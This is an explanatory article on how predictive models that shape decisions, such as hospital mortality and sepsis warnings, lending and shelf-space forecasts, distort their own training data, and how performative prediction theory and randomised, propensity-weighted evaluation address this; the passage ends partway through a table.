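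The researchers simulated how staff would respond to the predictions. They trained a model on earlier admissions, applied it to later ones, and then altered some of the recorded outcomes as if staff had acted. For example, where a model had correctly predicted a death, they sometimes changed the record to survival. They set the share of correct warnings altered this way, from 5% to 75%, and then trained new models on the altered records.

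The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the patients who died. A worse model therefore mainly produced more false alarms. They measured this by specificity, the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the final results for three scenarios.

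| Scenario | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | Specificity | 9–39% |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new one that predicts death | Specificity | 8–15% |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Effective accuracy | 1–28% |

These percentages are relative to the starting value. In the preprint's first scenario, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, a relative loss of 39% but a drop of 17 percentage points. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The drop occurred when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. Most of the damage came in the first one or two rounds of retraining, after which performance roughly levelled off. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the recursion.

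It is surprising that so few prevented deaths harmed the model so much, but another assumption may explain part of the effect. For the main results, the researchers also simulated neglect, in which staff pay less attention to patients the model rates as safe, by changing up to 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths. A model that must flag 90% of deaths then has to catch some patients who looked well, which it can do only by lowering its threshold, and this raises more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect.

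The second scenario shows that one model can bias the data used to train another. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a warning that prevents the injury may also prevent the death. The records used to train the new model contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of these 404 patients survived, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A hospital could therefore have this problem with the first model it builds to predict death.

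The third scenario involves no retraining. If staff act on the kidney model's warning, the patient's condition changes, and a prediction of death based on the earlier test results no longer applies. Vaid and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate only if it was correct and still applied. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the death model. Accuracy hardly changed when staff acted on 10%. Vaid and colleagues propose issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, which means paying for new tests.

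Researchers tried to repair the training data by leaving out patients whose treatment had changed because of a prediction, or by adding a feature that marked them. Neither method fully restored performance. Leaving these patients out also removes many of the sickest, whom a model most needs to learn from. Both methods require a record of which warnings staff acted on, and a hospital without one may have to discard the data of every patient the model flagged. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

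The simulation can't show how much accuracy models lose in real hospitals, because the researchers chose the rates of success and neglect instead of measuring them. It also doesn't support a decision to stop updating models. Vaid and colleagues point out that a model may also deteriorate without updates, since patients and medical practice change.

### False alarms that come true

In the main part of that simulation, correct warnings disappeared from the records because treatment worked. Wrong predictions can also change the records, when acting on them makes them come true. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues call the result of retraining a model on such records "error amplification". In their main example, taken from their earlier paper *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), a model wrongly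 labels an intensive-care patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies as a result.

Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 will die whatever the staff do and 900 will survive with full care. The model flags 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900. In the worst case, all 260 flagged patients receive palliative care and die. The records then show 280 deaths, and the model appears to have predicted 260 of them with no false alarms, even though 180 of the flagged patients would have survived with full care. The next model will learn from these records that patients like those 180 usually die.

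Adam and colleagues simulated this process with about 31,000 records from the Boston hospital. Once a year, they updated a model that predicted death within 48 hours, assuming that every false alarm came true. The model became worse at predicting the original outcomes. A hospital would not have noticed, because such a model can seem stable or even better when checked against the altered records. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing its predictions to staff, can't reveal the problem either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

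The damage depended heavily on the rate of false alarms. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Here, that threshold wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that flagged 9% of them gave better results over the following years.

When 20% of survivors got false alarms, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much more than a logistic regression, because a flexible model can fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, there was no clear difference between the two models. On a separate income dataset, frequent retraining did little extra harm if the developers kept all the old data, including the records from before the first model, but much more if they kept only recent data.

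The assumption that every false alarm comes true is extreme, and Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier research on feedback loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. Adam and colleagues also ran tests in which only some false alarms came true. When 20% of survivors got false alarms and a random half of these came true, the model deteriorated less than when 10% got false alarms and all of them came true. So occasional correction by doctors may help more than one would expect from the number of errors they correct.

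Adam and colleagues tested three methods of identifying the false labels afterwards, and none did better than chance on a dataset about credit risk. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was a crude one, leaving out of the new training data every patient the model had flagged.

Adam and colleagues also cite evidence from a real market. In a 2020 analysis, Malik found that automated house-price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in prices, particularly by inflating them when the estimates were too high.

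### Accurate models that do harm

A self-fulfilling prediction can come from an accurate model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can be accurate when a hospital adopts it, remain good at ranking patients afterwards, and still harm them.

Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the treatment had been helping these patients, and the centre now gives it only to people it does not help.

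The usual check would not reveal this. Researchers often judge a model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive for six months, and the AUC is 0.60. When it stops treating the first group, only 20 of them survive, while 60 of the second group still do. Twenty more people have died, but the AUC has risen to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups is larger.

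A calibration check would do better here. The model predicted 40% survival for the first group and only 20% survived, so comparing the figures would show that something had changed for the worse. But routine retraining would remove this warning sign, because the new model would predict 20%, match the records and have a higher AUC than the old model had at the start.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration that may seem odd at first. Suppose that a model is well calibrated on the old records and is still well calibrated after it starts to guide treatment. Then, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The model was therefore useless for choosing treatments. (The stable score of 0.357 in the earlier example is no exception, because it is calibrated only on records from its own use. On the records from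 before any model, it would be much too low.)

Whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign depends on what the model predicts and on what the hospital did before.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
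| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis warning belongs in the first row. If the extra treatment works, high-risk patients do almost as well as the others, so the two groups are harder to separate and the model's AUC falls. The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row.

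The table is based on a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier practice that was the same for everybody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases to future work. In numerical experiments in this setting, they found that harmful models could have a rising AUC even without unusually strong treatment effects, and that the rise could exceed 0.1.

Doctors sometimes give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients treatment that seems futile. They also object that the US and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring such models concentrates on predictive performance, which can look good while patients are being harmed.

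### When falling accuracy is good news

Two hypothetical hospitals use the same sepsis model with the same kinds of patient. In the first, staff ignore the warnings, and 50 of every 100 flagged patients go into shock, as the model predicted. In the second, staff respond to the warnings, and only 10 do. The model prevents 40 cases per 100 flagged patients in the second hospital but looks less accurate there, so anyone who judged it by accuracy might withdraw it from that hospital and would keep it in the first, where it has no effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy. Doctors may also lose trust in a model that seems to raise so many false alarms.

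Falling accuracy can still mean that a model has become worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model and note that a low AUC might mean either that a model works poorly with new patients or that it has helped them.

Other records can help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice, because poor accuracy is more likely to indicate success if they usually follow it. The total number of bad outcomes also helps. If the warnings prevented 40 cases of shock, the hospital should have about 40 fewer cases overall. If the model has instead become worse at identifying the right patients, those cases should appear among the patients it did not flag.

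Such a before-and-after comparison can still mislead, since a new drug or a change in the patients could also reduce the number of cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or teams have access to the model, then compare how the patients in each group fare. Such a trial can take several years, and the model may need recalibrating and testing again by the time it ends.

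## When does repeated retraining settle, and is the result any good?

The hospital's scores settled when the observed risk responded weakly enough to them. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues extended this condition to models with many parameters, and to populations in which both features and outcomes respond to the model. In their theory, performative prediction, retraining can settle on a model that is worse than another the organisation could have used.

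### From a model to the data it produces

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one record, z. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over a fixed distribution of records. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of records that results from deploying θ. The map can describe changes in outcomes, behaviour or both, and the organisation usually doesn't know the map in advance.

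Naive retraining then becomes repeated risk minimisation, in which each model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

Suppose a shop must decide how much shelf space to give a product. It forecasts an income of θ per metre and provides θ metres, which costs θ²/2. If the actual income per metre is z, the loss (cost minus income) is θ²/2 − zθ. For any fixed average income, this loss is lowest when the forecast equals the average. But a longer display attracts more buyers, so the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ. Each retraining therefore gives

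θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.25θₜ.

Starting from a forecast of zero, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 1, 1.25, 1.31 and 1.33, which approach 4/3. At that value, the forecast equals the income it produces, so the model is stable.

### Why a weak response makes retraining settle

The convergence theorem depends on three numbers.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How far the data can move when θ changes by 1 | 0.25 |
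| β (smoothness) | How much the slope of the loss can change when a record changes by 1 | 1 |
| γ (curvature) | How fast, at least, the slope of the loss rises as θ increases | 1 |

The theory measures how far the data's distribution moves using the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other.

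Perdomo and colleagues proved that if εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is 0.25 for the shop and 0.4 for the hospital whose observed risk was 0.5 − 0.4 × score.

To see why, take any two models, θ and φ, and let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after θ has been in use.

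1. Their data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters.
2. At any given point, the slopes of the average loss over the two sets of data therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. The average loss over φ's data has its minimum at G(φ), so its slope there is zero. The average loss over θ's data can then have a slope of at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ at the same point.
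4. But the average loss over θ's data has its own minimum at G(θ), and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. So γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ) is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If the ratio is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it.

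An organisation chooses its loss function, so it can work out β and γ. It can also raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters, but this worsens the fit. The sensitivity ε depends on how people respond, and the organisation can only estimate it.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. If the shop's average income is 1 + 1.2θ, the ratio is 1.2, and the forecasts run 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing. If an outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, as at the hospital with a treatment threshold, and no stable model exists. Even a tiny response to the forecast can prevent settling if the loss has no curvature. When the loss is a straight line in θ, the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range, and a slight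 change in the data can move it to the other end.

These are worst cases, and retraining can still settle when the ratio is above 1. For example, a model might strongly affect how much incomes vary but not their average. The data would then change a lot, but the shop's best forecast would stay the same.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) proved that with a fixed number of records per round, retraining never settles exactly, even in simple cases. The remaining error may be small. If the shop's incomes have a standard deviation of 1 and it uses 100 records each time, its forecast is typically off from the stable value by 0.103, compared with 0.1 from ordinary sampling error alone. If the average changed by 0.95 instead of 0.25 for each unit of θ, the typical error would be 0.32.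 Kabra and Patel show that the error disappears if the number of records grows over time, or if a penalty keeps each new model progressively closer to the last.

The organisation must also choose whether to deploy every small update immediately or improve the model on many records before releasing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that immediate deployment works well when the response to the model is weak, while waiting converges faster when the response is strong.

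### A stable model may not be the best one

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. For the shop, the average loss once the response is counted is

θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ.

At the stable forecast of 4/3 this is about −0.89, a profit of 0.89. The minimum is at θ = 2, where the profit is 1. Retraining does not reach this minimum because it treats the income per metre as fixed and leaves out the extra income that a longer shelf would bring on every metre.

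Retraining would move the shop away from the optimum even if it started there. At the optimal 2 metres of shelf, income averages 1.5 per metre, so retraining gives a recommended length of 1.5 metres and an expected profit of 1.125. When the shop makes the change, income per metre falls and profit is only 0.94. Further retraining moves the shelf length back towards 4/3 metres.

An organisation can check whether its model is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing if it gets the same model. This doesn't establish whether the model is optimal, because current data don't show the data another model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

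An example by Perdomo and colleagues shows that the optimal model may be wrong about the outcomes. Suppose there are two kinds of case, and when the model predicts 50% for both, the true chance of the outcome is 70% for one and 30% for the other. Raising or lowering a prediction by one percentage point moves the true chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions are correct. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, when the true chances are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push the true chances closer to 0% or 100%.

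Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by 1. If the shop can use at most 2 metres, L is 2 and the limit is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3. So a stable model is nearly optimal when people hardly respond, but the guarantee weakens as the response grows.

### What a penalty can correct

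The size of the gap also depends on the loss function. If the shop cared only about accurate forecasts, it would use the squared error (θ − z)²/2, which equals its present loss plus z²/2. Retraining treats z as given, so the extra term leaves the stable forecast at 4/3, but it changes the optimal forecast to 4/3 as well. Kabra and Patel prove that the stable and optimal models coincide for losses of this kind when the model shifts only the average of the data.

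They also show that the stable and optimal models no longer coincide once the model affects the spread of incomes. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 1 + 0.3θ. Retraining still leads to θ = 4/3, because the best forecast for any given set of incomes depends only on their average. The optimum is now about 0.69, since a lower forecast makes incomes less variable. The stable model's loss is 16% higher than the optimal model's.

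Regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large or fast-changing parameters, can close this gap. With a penalty of 0.7 × θ²/2, retraining converges to 0.69. Kabra and Patel therefore guarantee an optimal model here, not just a stable one. But the right penalty depends on exactly how the average and the spread respond to θ, and a shop that knew this could calculate the optimum directly. A badly chosen penalty can also make the forecast worse. Under the shop's original loss, the optimum was larger than the stable forecast, so a penalty on large values would move the forecast further from the optimum.

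Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a penalty for another purpose, to make retraining settle when the response is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. The average watch time is q + bf, where q reflects the video's quality, f is the prediction in use and b is the strength of the feedback. With squared error and a penalty δ on squared predictions, retraining gives

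fₜ₊₁ = (q + bfₜ) / (1 + δ).

If b is 3 and there is no penalty, the predictions roughly triple in every round. With a penalty of δ = 6, they settle at q/4. These predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly by quality. The guarantee therefore concerns the ranking, and the final model is neither optimal nor stable under the original squared error. Even the ranking can be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others.

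Hardt also shows that the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two successive retrainings, because each change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the one before. This calculation fails if watch times are also changing for outside reasons. The simple formula can't hold for every prediction, because with b = 3 and no penalty, the only stable prediction is −q/2, a negative watch time.

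### Stability for a mixture of models

Two papers from 2026 remove the requirement of a weak response by letting an organisation randomise over several models. The first is *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026).

If the outcome is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Retraining on all the data so far gives the forecasts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching one half. About half of the outcomes are then 1, and no single forecast would fit the pooled outcomes better than one half does. The list of forecasts is nearly a stable mixture. In a stable mixture, the organisation picks a model from the list at random each time, and no single model would have a lower average loss on the resulting data.

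Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret online algorithm, which updates its model as records arrive, produces such a mixture however the data respond. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same records, ignoring that another model would have produced different records. "No-regret" means that the average regret per round tends to zero. After T rounds, the mixture of all the models used is within Regret(T)/T of perfect stability. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Common methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each record, satisfy the no-regret condition.

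This result is much more general than the 2020 theorem, but it doesn't guarantee a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding such a model is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is clearly above 1, which means no fast algorithm is known for it. A stable mixture can also be a poor outcome. The hospital that retrained on all its past data was close to one, and it treated its high-risk patients only about half the time.

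Reaching stability can also take too many deployments. For a general convex loss, coming within 0.01 of stability could take about 10,000 deployments, whereas a large social media platform might release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that needs about d × log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted shortfall from stability. The method repeatedly cuts away part of the range where the parameters could lie. For 10 parameters and a shortfall of 0.01, it needs about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A model with a million parameters would still need millions, and the paper proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted shortfall is small.

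The method also guarantees a stable mixture of models, whatever the response. If εβ/γ is at most 1 and the other conditions of the 2020 theorem hold, the organisation can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture.

Reusing old data can also help in the original setting. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) combined data from earlier deployments with the latest data. They proved that retraining then reaches a single stable model in a wider class of problems, and it converged faster in their experiments.

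### How selective labels break the guarantee

All these results assume that the organisation sees a fair sample of the records its model produces, including the outcomes. A lender with selective labels sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on approved cases alone can go as far wrong as the range of parameters allows, even if the population doesn't respond to the model.

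Their proof uses just two kinds of applicant, with x = −1 for 90% of them and x = 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and its predicted chance of repayment is

1 / (1 + e^(−θx)).

The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If θ is above zero, it approves the applicants with x = 1 and refuses the rest.

If the bank had every applicant's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0. The model can only raise its prediction for one kind of applicant by lowering it for the other, and the 90% carry more weight in the fit. It therefore predicts 50% for everyone, and the bank approves them all. Retraining on complete data reaches this stable model in one step from any starting point.

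Suppose the bank starts with any θ above zero and retrains only on the applicants it approved. They all have x = 1 and they all repaid, so a larger θ always fits better and the new model has θ = B. If B is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. The bank keeps refusing them, and retraining gives θ = B again.

The example uses a very restricted model, and a more flexible one might extrapolate better. But it shows that the convergence theorem doesn't apply to a lender with selective labels, because the lender's retraining minimises average loss over approved applicants rather than all applicants.

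Valdrighi and colleagues propose a robust procedure, which uses the features of refused applicants and prepares for the worst about their outcomes. If a refused applicant would repay with probability p, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + pΔ. Here ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant defaults, and Δ is the difference in loss if the applicant repays instead. The bank doesn't know p, but it may know that p lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The procedure gives each refused applicant the loss

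ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

a smooth formula that is never lower than the worst case in that range. Approved applicants keep their ordinary loss.

The bank can always use limits of 0 and 1, which require no assumptions. In the two-point example, this lowers θ from B to about 0.105 and raises the predicted chance for the refused applicants from 0.7% to 47%. That is still below 50%, so the bank continues to refuse them.

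The limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying can be narrower if similar applicants have similar chances. For example, if the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants' features, and approved applicants one unit away repay 60% of the time, the refused applicant's chance must be between 45% and 75%. As successive models approve different people, the limits can only become narrower.

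Let κ be the largest gap, across all models in use, between one robust update and one update with complete labels, and let η = εβ/γ. If η is below 1, the robust models eventually stay within κ/(1 − η) of the true stable model. For a logistic regression, κ is at most a constant times the share of applicants refused times the average width of their limits. If the bank refuses 40% of applicants, the average width is 0.1 and the constant is 5, then κ is at most 0.2. With η = 0.5, the models end up within 0.4 of the stable one. The bound doesn't prove that the models settle, because they could keep moving within that distance.

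Valdrighi and colleagues tested the procedure in a lending simulation based on FICO scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The procedure came closer to the stable model than any alternative that had no access to the missing labels. Khorsandi and colleagues' method did almost exactly as badly as retraining on approved applicants alone, because reusing old data can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded.

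For the main results, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that the bank knew how quickly repayment chances change between similar applicants. A lender with a strict threshold can't learn this rate from approved applicants alone. When the assumed value was up to 50% too high or too low, the final distance from the stable model ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, compared with 0.212 for the correct value. Values that were too low gave smaller distances, but the theoretical guarantee may not hold for them. In a further test, they estimated the rate from a small set of applicants whom the simulated bank approved at random.

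### Do real systems meet the conditions?

A logistic regression with a penalty has the curvature that the 2020 theorem requires, but a neural network generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters. This assumption is also more realistic because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, most organisations keep their models private, so people can react only to the predictions.

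Farina and Perdomo argue that the early assumptions are "patently false in practice", because a tiny change in a score can decide whether someone gets treatment. In Wisconsin's public schools, they report, the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. But the data as a whole may still change only slightly when the model does. If only 1% of pupils score within a point of the cutoff, a new model that moves every score by less than a point changes the decision for at most 1% of pupils. The objection is strongest when many similar cases lie close to the threshold.

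The theory also assumes that people finish responding to each model before the next retraining. Drivers may adapt to a new route forecast within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn what a lender rewards. A bank that retrains every year would then see a mixture of responses to several past models. Researchers have extended the theory to gradual responses, but Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for cases where each real deployment takes too long to show its effect.

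Other organisations may be retraining at the same time. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study competing decision-makers, such as banks whose applicants respond to every bank's rules. Under conditions like those of the single-model theorem, repeated retraining leads them to a joint stable point, where refitting each bank's model to its current data would leave it unchanged. A bank might still do better by accounting for how its own model affects applicants.

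Nobody appears to have measured ε in the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. Such a study would be expensive and might be unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed. Since ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, comparing two deployments gives a lower bound on it but no upper bound. Most experiments therefore take a real dataset and add an assumed response. For example, when Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring, they set ε themselves by choosing how easily applicants could change their features.

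Field studies have looked at the narrower question of whether predictions affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout warnings that tested for such an effect by including the warning as an input when predicting graduation. Hardt cites 2024 research as evidence that a model's influence in real settings is too large to treat as a small error. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses data from the German employment service to illustrate limits on a model's error when an agency tries it in some job centres and then extends it to all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions) that can detect an effect on outcomes while an organisation is still collecting training data.

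An organisation can also track how much the parameters change at each retraining. If each change is clearly smaller than the last, the models are probably settling, whatever the value of ε, but not necessarily in the right place. In the two-point example, the bank's model stops changing after one retraining, when it is as far from the true stable model as it can be.

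## How does deliberate randomisation restore reliable learning?

A bank that retrains its lending model only on approved loans can keep refusing good applicants indefinitely. It can correct this by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, as long as it picks them at random with known probabilities. Their repayments then show how the applicants it still refuses would have done.

### Why the draw has to be random

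A random draw doesn't depend on anything about the applicants, so the people it selects resemble those it passes over, apart from chance differences. This is true of traits the bank recorded and of those it didn't, such as the impression applicants made at interview. If loan officers chose the exceptions instead, they would favour people who seemed reliable, and the repayment rate would look too high.

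*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the Bing search engine, explains that if a treatment is assigned purely at random, no hidden common cause can explain a link between the treatment and the outcome. The same reasoning applies to a feedback loop. An old model's errors affect new data through the model's choice of action, so they can't affect the cases where the action is chosen at random.

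The bank doesn't have to randomise everything. If it approved every applicant with a 50% chance, its loans would be a fair sample of the whole population, but this would be very expensive, and a court that did the same would be releasing defendants on a coin toss. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is enough for every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. They add that a fixed scheme, such as approving every hundredth applicant, could also work. (It would have to be one that neither applicants nor staff could exploit.)

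### What 200 random loans reveal

The bank in the earlier example refused a group with a true repayment rate of 85%, because only 15 of its first 20 borrowers repaid. Suppose that 10,000 more people from this group apply and the bank approves each with a 2% chance. It makes about 200 loans, and about 170 of the borrowers repay. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

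√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. Pooled with the first 20 loans, the results give 185 repayments in 220, or 84%. This is above the break-even rate of 80%, so the bank starts lending to the group again. There is only about a 3% chance that bad luck will keep the pooled estimate below 80%.

The pooled figure is slightly too low on average, because the bank runs this experiment only on groups whose first borrowers did badly. The 200 random loans alone give an unbiased estimate.

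The 2% is the propensity, the chance that the policy gave to the action it took. It can differ between kinds of applicant, so let p(x) be the chance of approval for someone with features x. Let A be 1 if the bank approves the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 otherwise. The inverse-propensity estimate of the repayment rate among all n applicants is

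V = (1/n) × the sum of A·Y / p(x).

Each approved applicant counts as 1/p(x) people, which is 50 in this example. A refused applicant adds zero, so the bank doesn't need to know that person's Y.

To see why this is unbiased, take one applicant, whose x and Y are fixed, and average over the draw:

E[A·Y / p(x)] = P(A = 1 | x, Y) · Y / p(x) = p(x) · Y / p(x) = Y.

The middle step requires the chance of approval to depend only on x. It fails if officers overrule the draw because of something they noticed in the interview. The last step requires p(x) to be above zero, which is the overlap condition that a strict threshold violates.

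### Large weights and how to tame them

Each loan counts for 50 people, so chance variation in the number of approvals has a large effect on the inverse-propensity estimate. Its standard error in this example is 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the simple average of the 200 loans. If exactly 85% of borrowers repay, the formula gives 91% when the bank happens to make 215 loans and 79% when it makes 185. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by n removes this error, but according to the Bing study, it gives wrong answers when the data barely cover some kinds of case.

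Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, analyse another solution. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction m(x) for every applicant and uses the random loans only to correct it:

V = (1/n) × the sum of [m(x) + A·(Y − m(x)) / p(x)].

Suppose the bank's model still predicts 75% repayment for everyone in the group. The random loans show that actual repayment averages 10 points higher, and the formula adds this difference.

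| Estimate | Average result (truth: 85%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction alone | 75% | None, but always 10 points too low |
| Inverse propensity | 85% | 6.5 points |
| Doubly robust, using the same model | 85% | 2.6 points |

The method is called doubly robust because the result is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the error in the result is the product of the two errors. For example, if the bank's propensities are off by 10% and its predictions by 10 points, the doubly robust estimate is off by 1 point, while inverse propensity alone would be off by 8.5 points.

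Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets in which each case belongs to one of several classes. They hid the outcome of every option except one chosen at random, then compared each estimate with the true value from the full data. The doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than the inverse-propensity ones, and classifiers trained with them were more accurate on all nine datasets.

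Clipping keeps a few extreme weights from distorting the estimate. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants look so risky that the bank gives each only a 0.1% chance of approval. A loan to one of them counts for 1,000 people, so a single repayment raises the estimate for all 10,000 applicants by 10 percentage points. The Bing researchers gave a weight of zero to any case whose weight exceeded a chosen limit, typically the fifth-largest weight in their data. If the bank's limit excludes these 500 people, its estimate is too low, but by at most 5 percentage points, since they make up 5% of applicants.

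The bank then has two separate measures of uncertainty. If most of the uncertainty comes from the excluded applicants, the bank should approve more people like them, but if most comes from ordinary sampling error, it only needs more data of the same kind.

Propensity weights are not always necessary. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models to sort messages into categories using feedback, simulated from known answers, that showed only whether the chosen category was right. The earlier model that made the choices had sampled from its own probabilities 90% of the time and evenly from all options the rest of the time. Adding propensity weights did not improve the results, as theory predicts for a model flexible enough to represent the true outcome rates. In the main log, 58% of the recorded mistakes involved options other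 than the earlier model's top-ranked choice, which it would never have tried without randomness.

### Testing a policy that nobody has used

An organisation can use a log of randomised decisions to estimate how a different policy would have performed, a method called off-policy evaluation. For each case, the analyst checks whether the new policy would have taken the logged action. If so, the case contributes its outcome divided by the propensity of that action. Otherwise it contributes zero.

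Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores 0.80 or more and 2% of the rest. It wants to know how much it would earn with a threshold of 0.70. Four of its log entries might look like this.

| Score | Decision in the log | Propensity | Profit | Same decision under the new policy? | Contribution |
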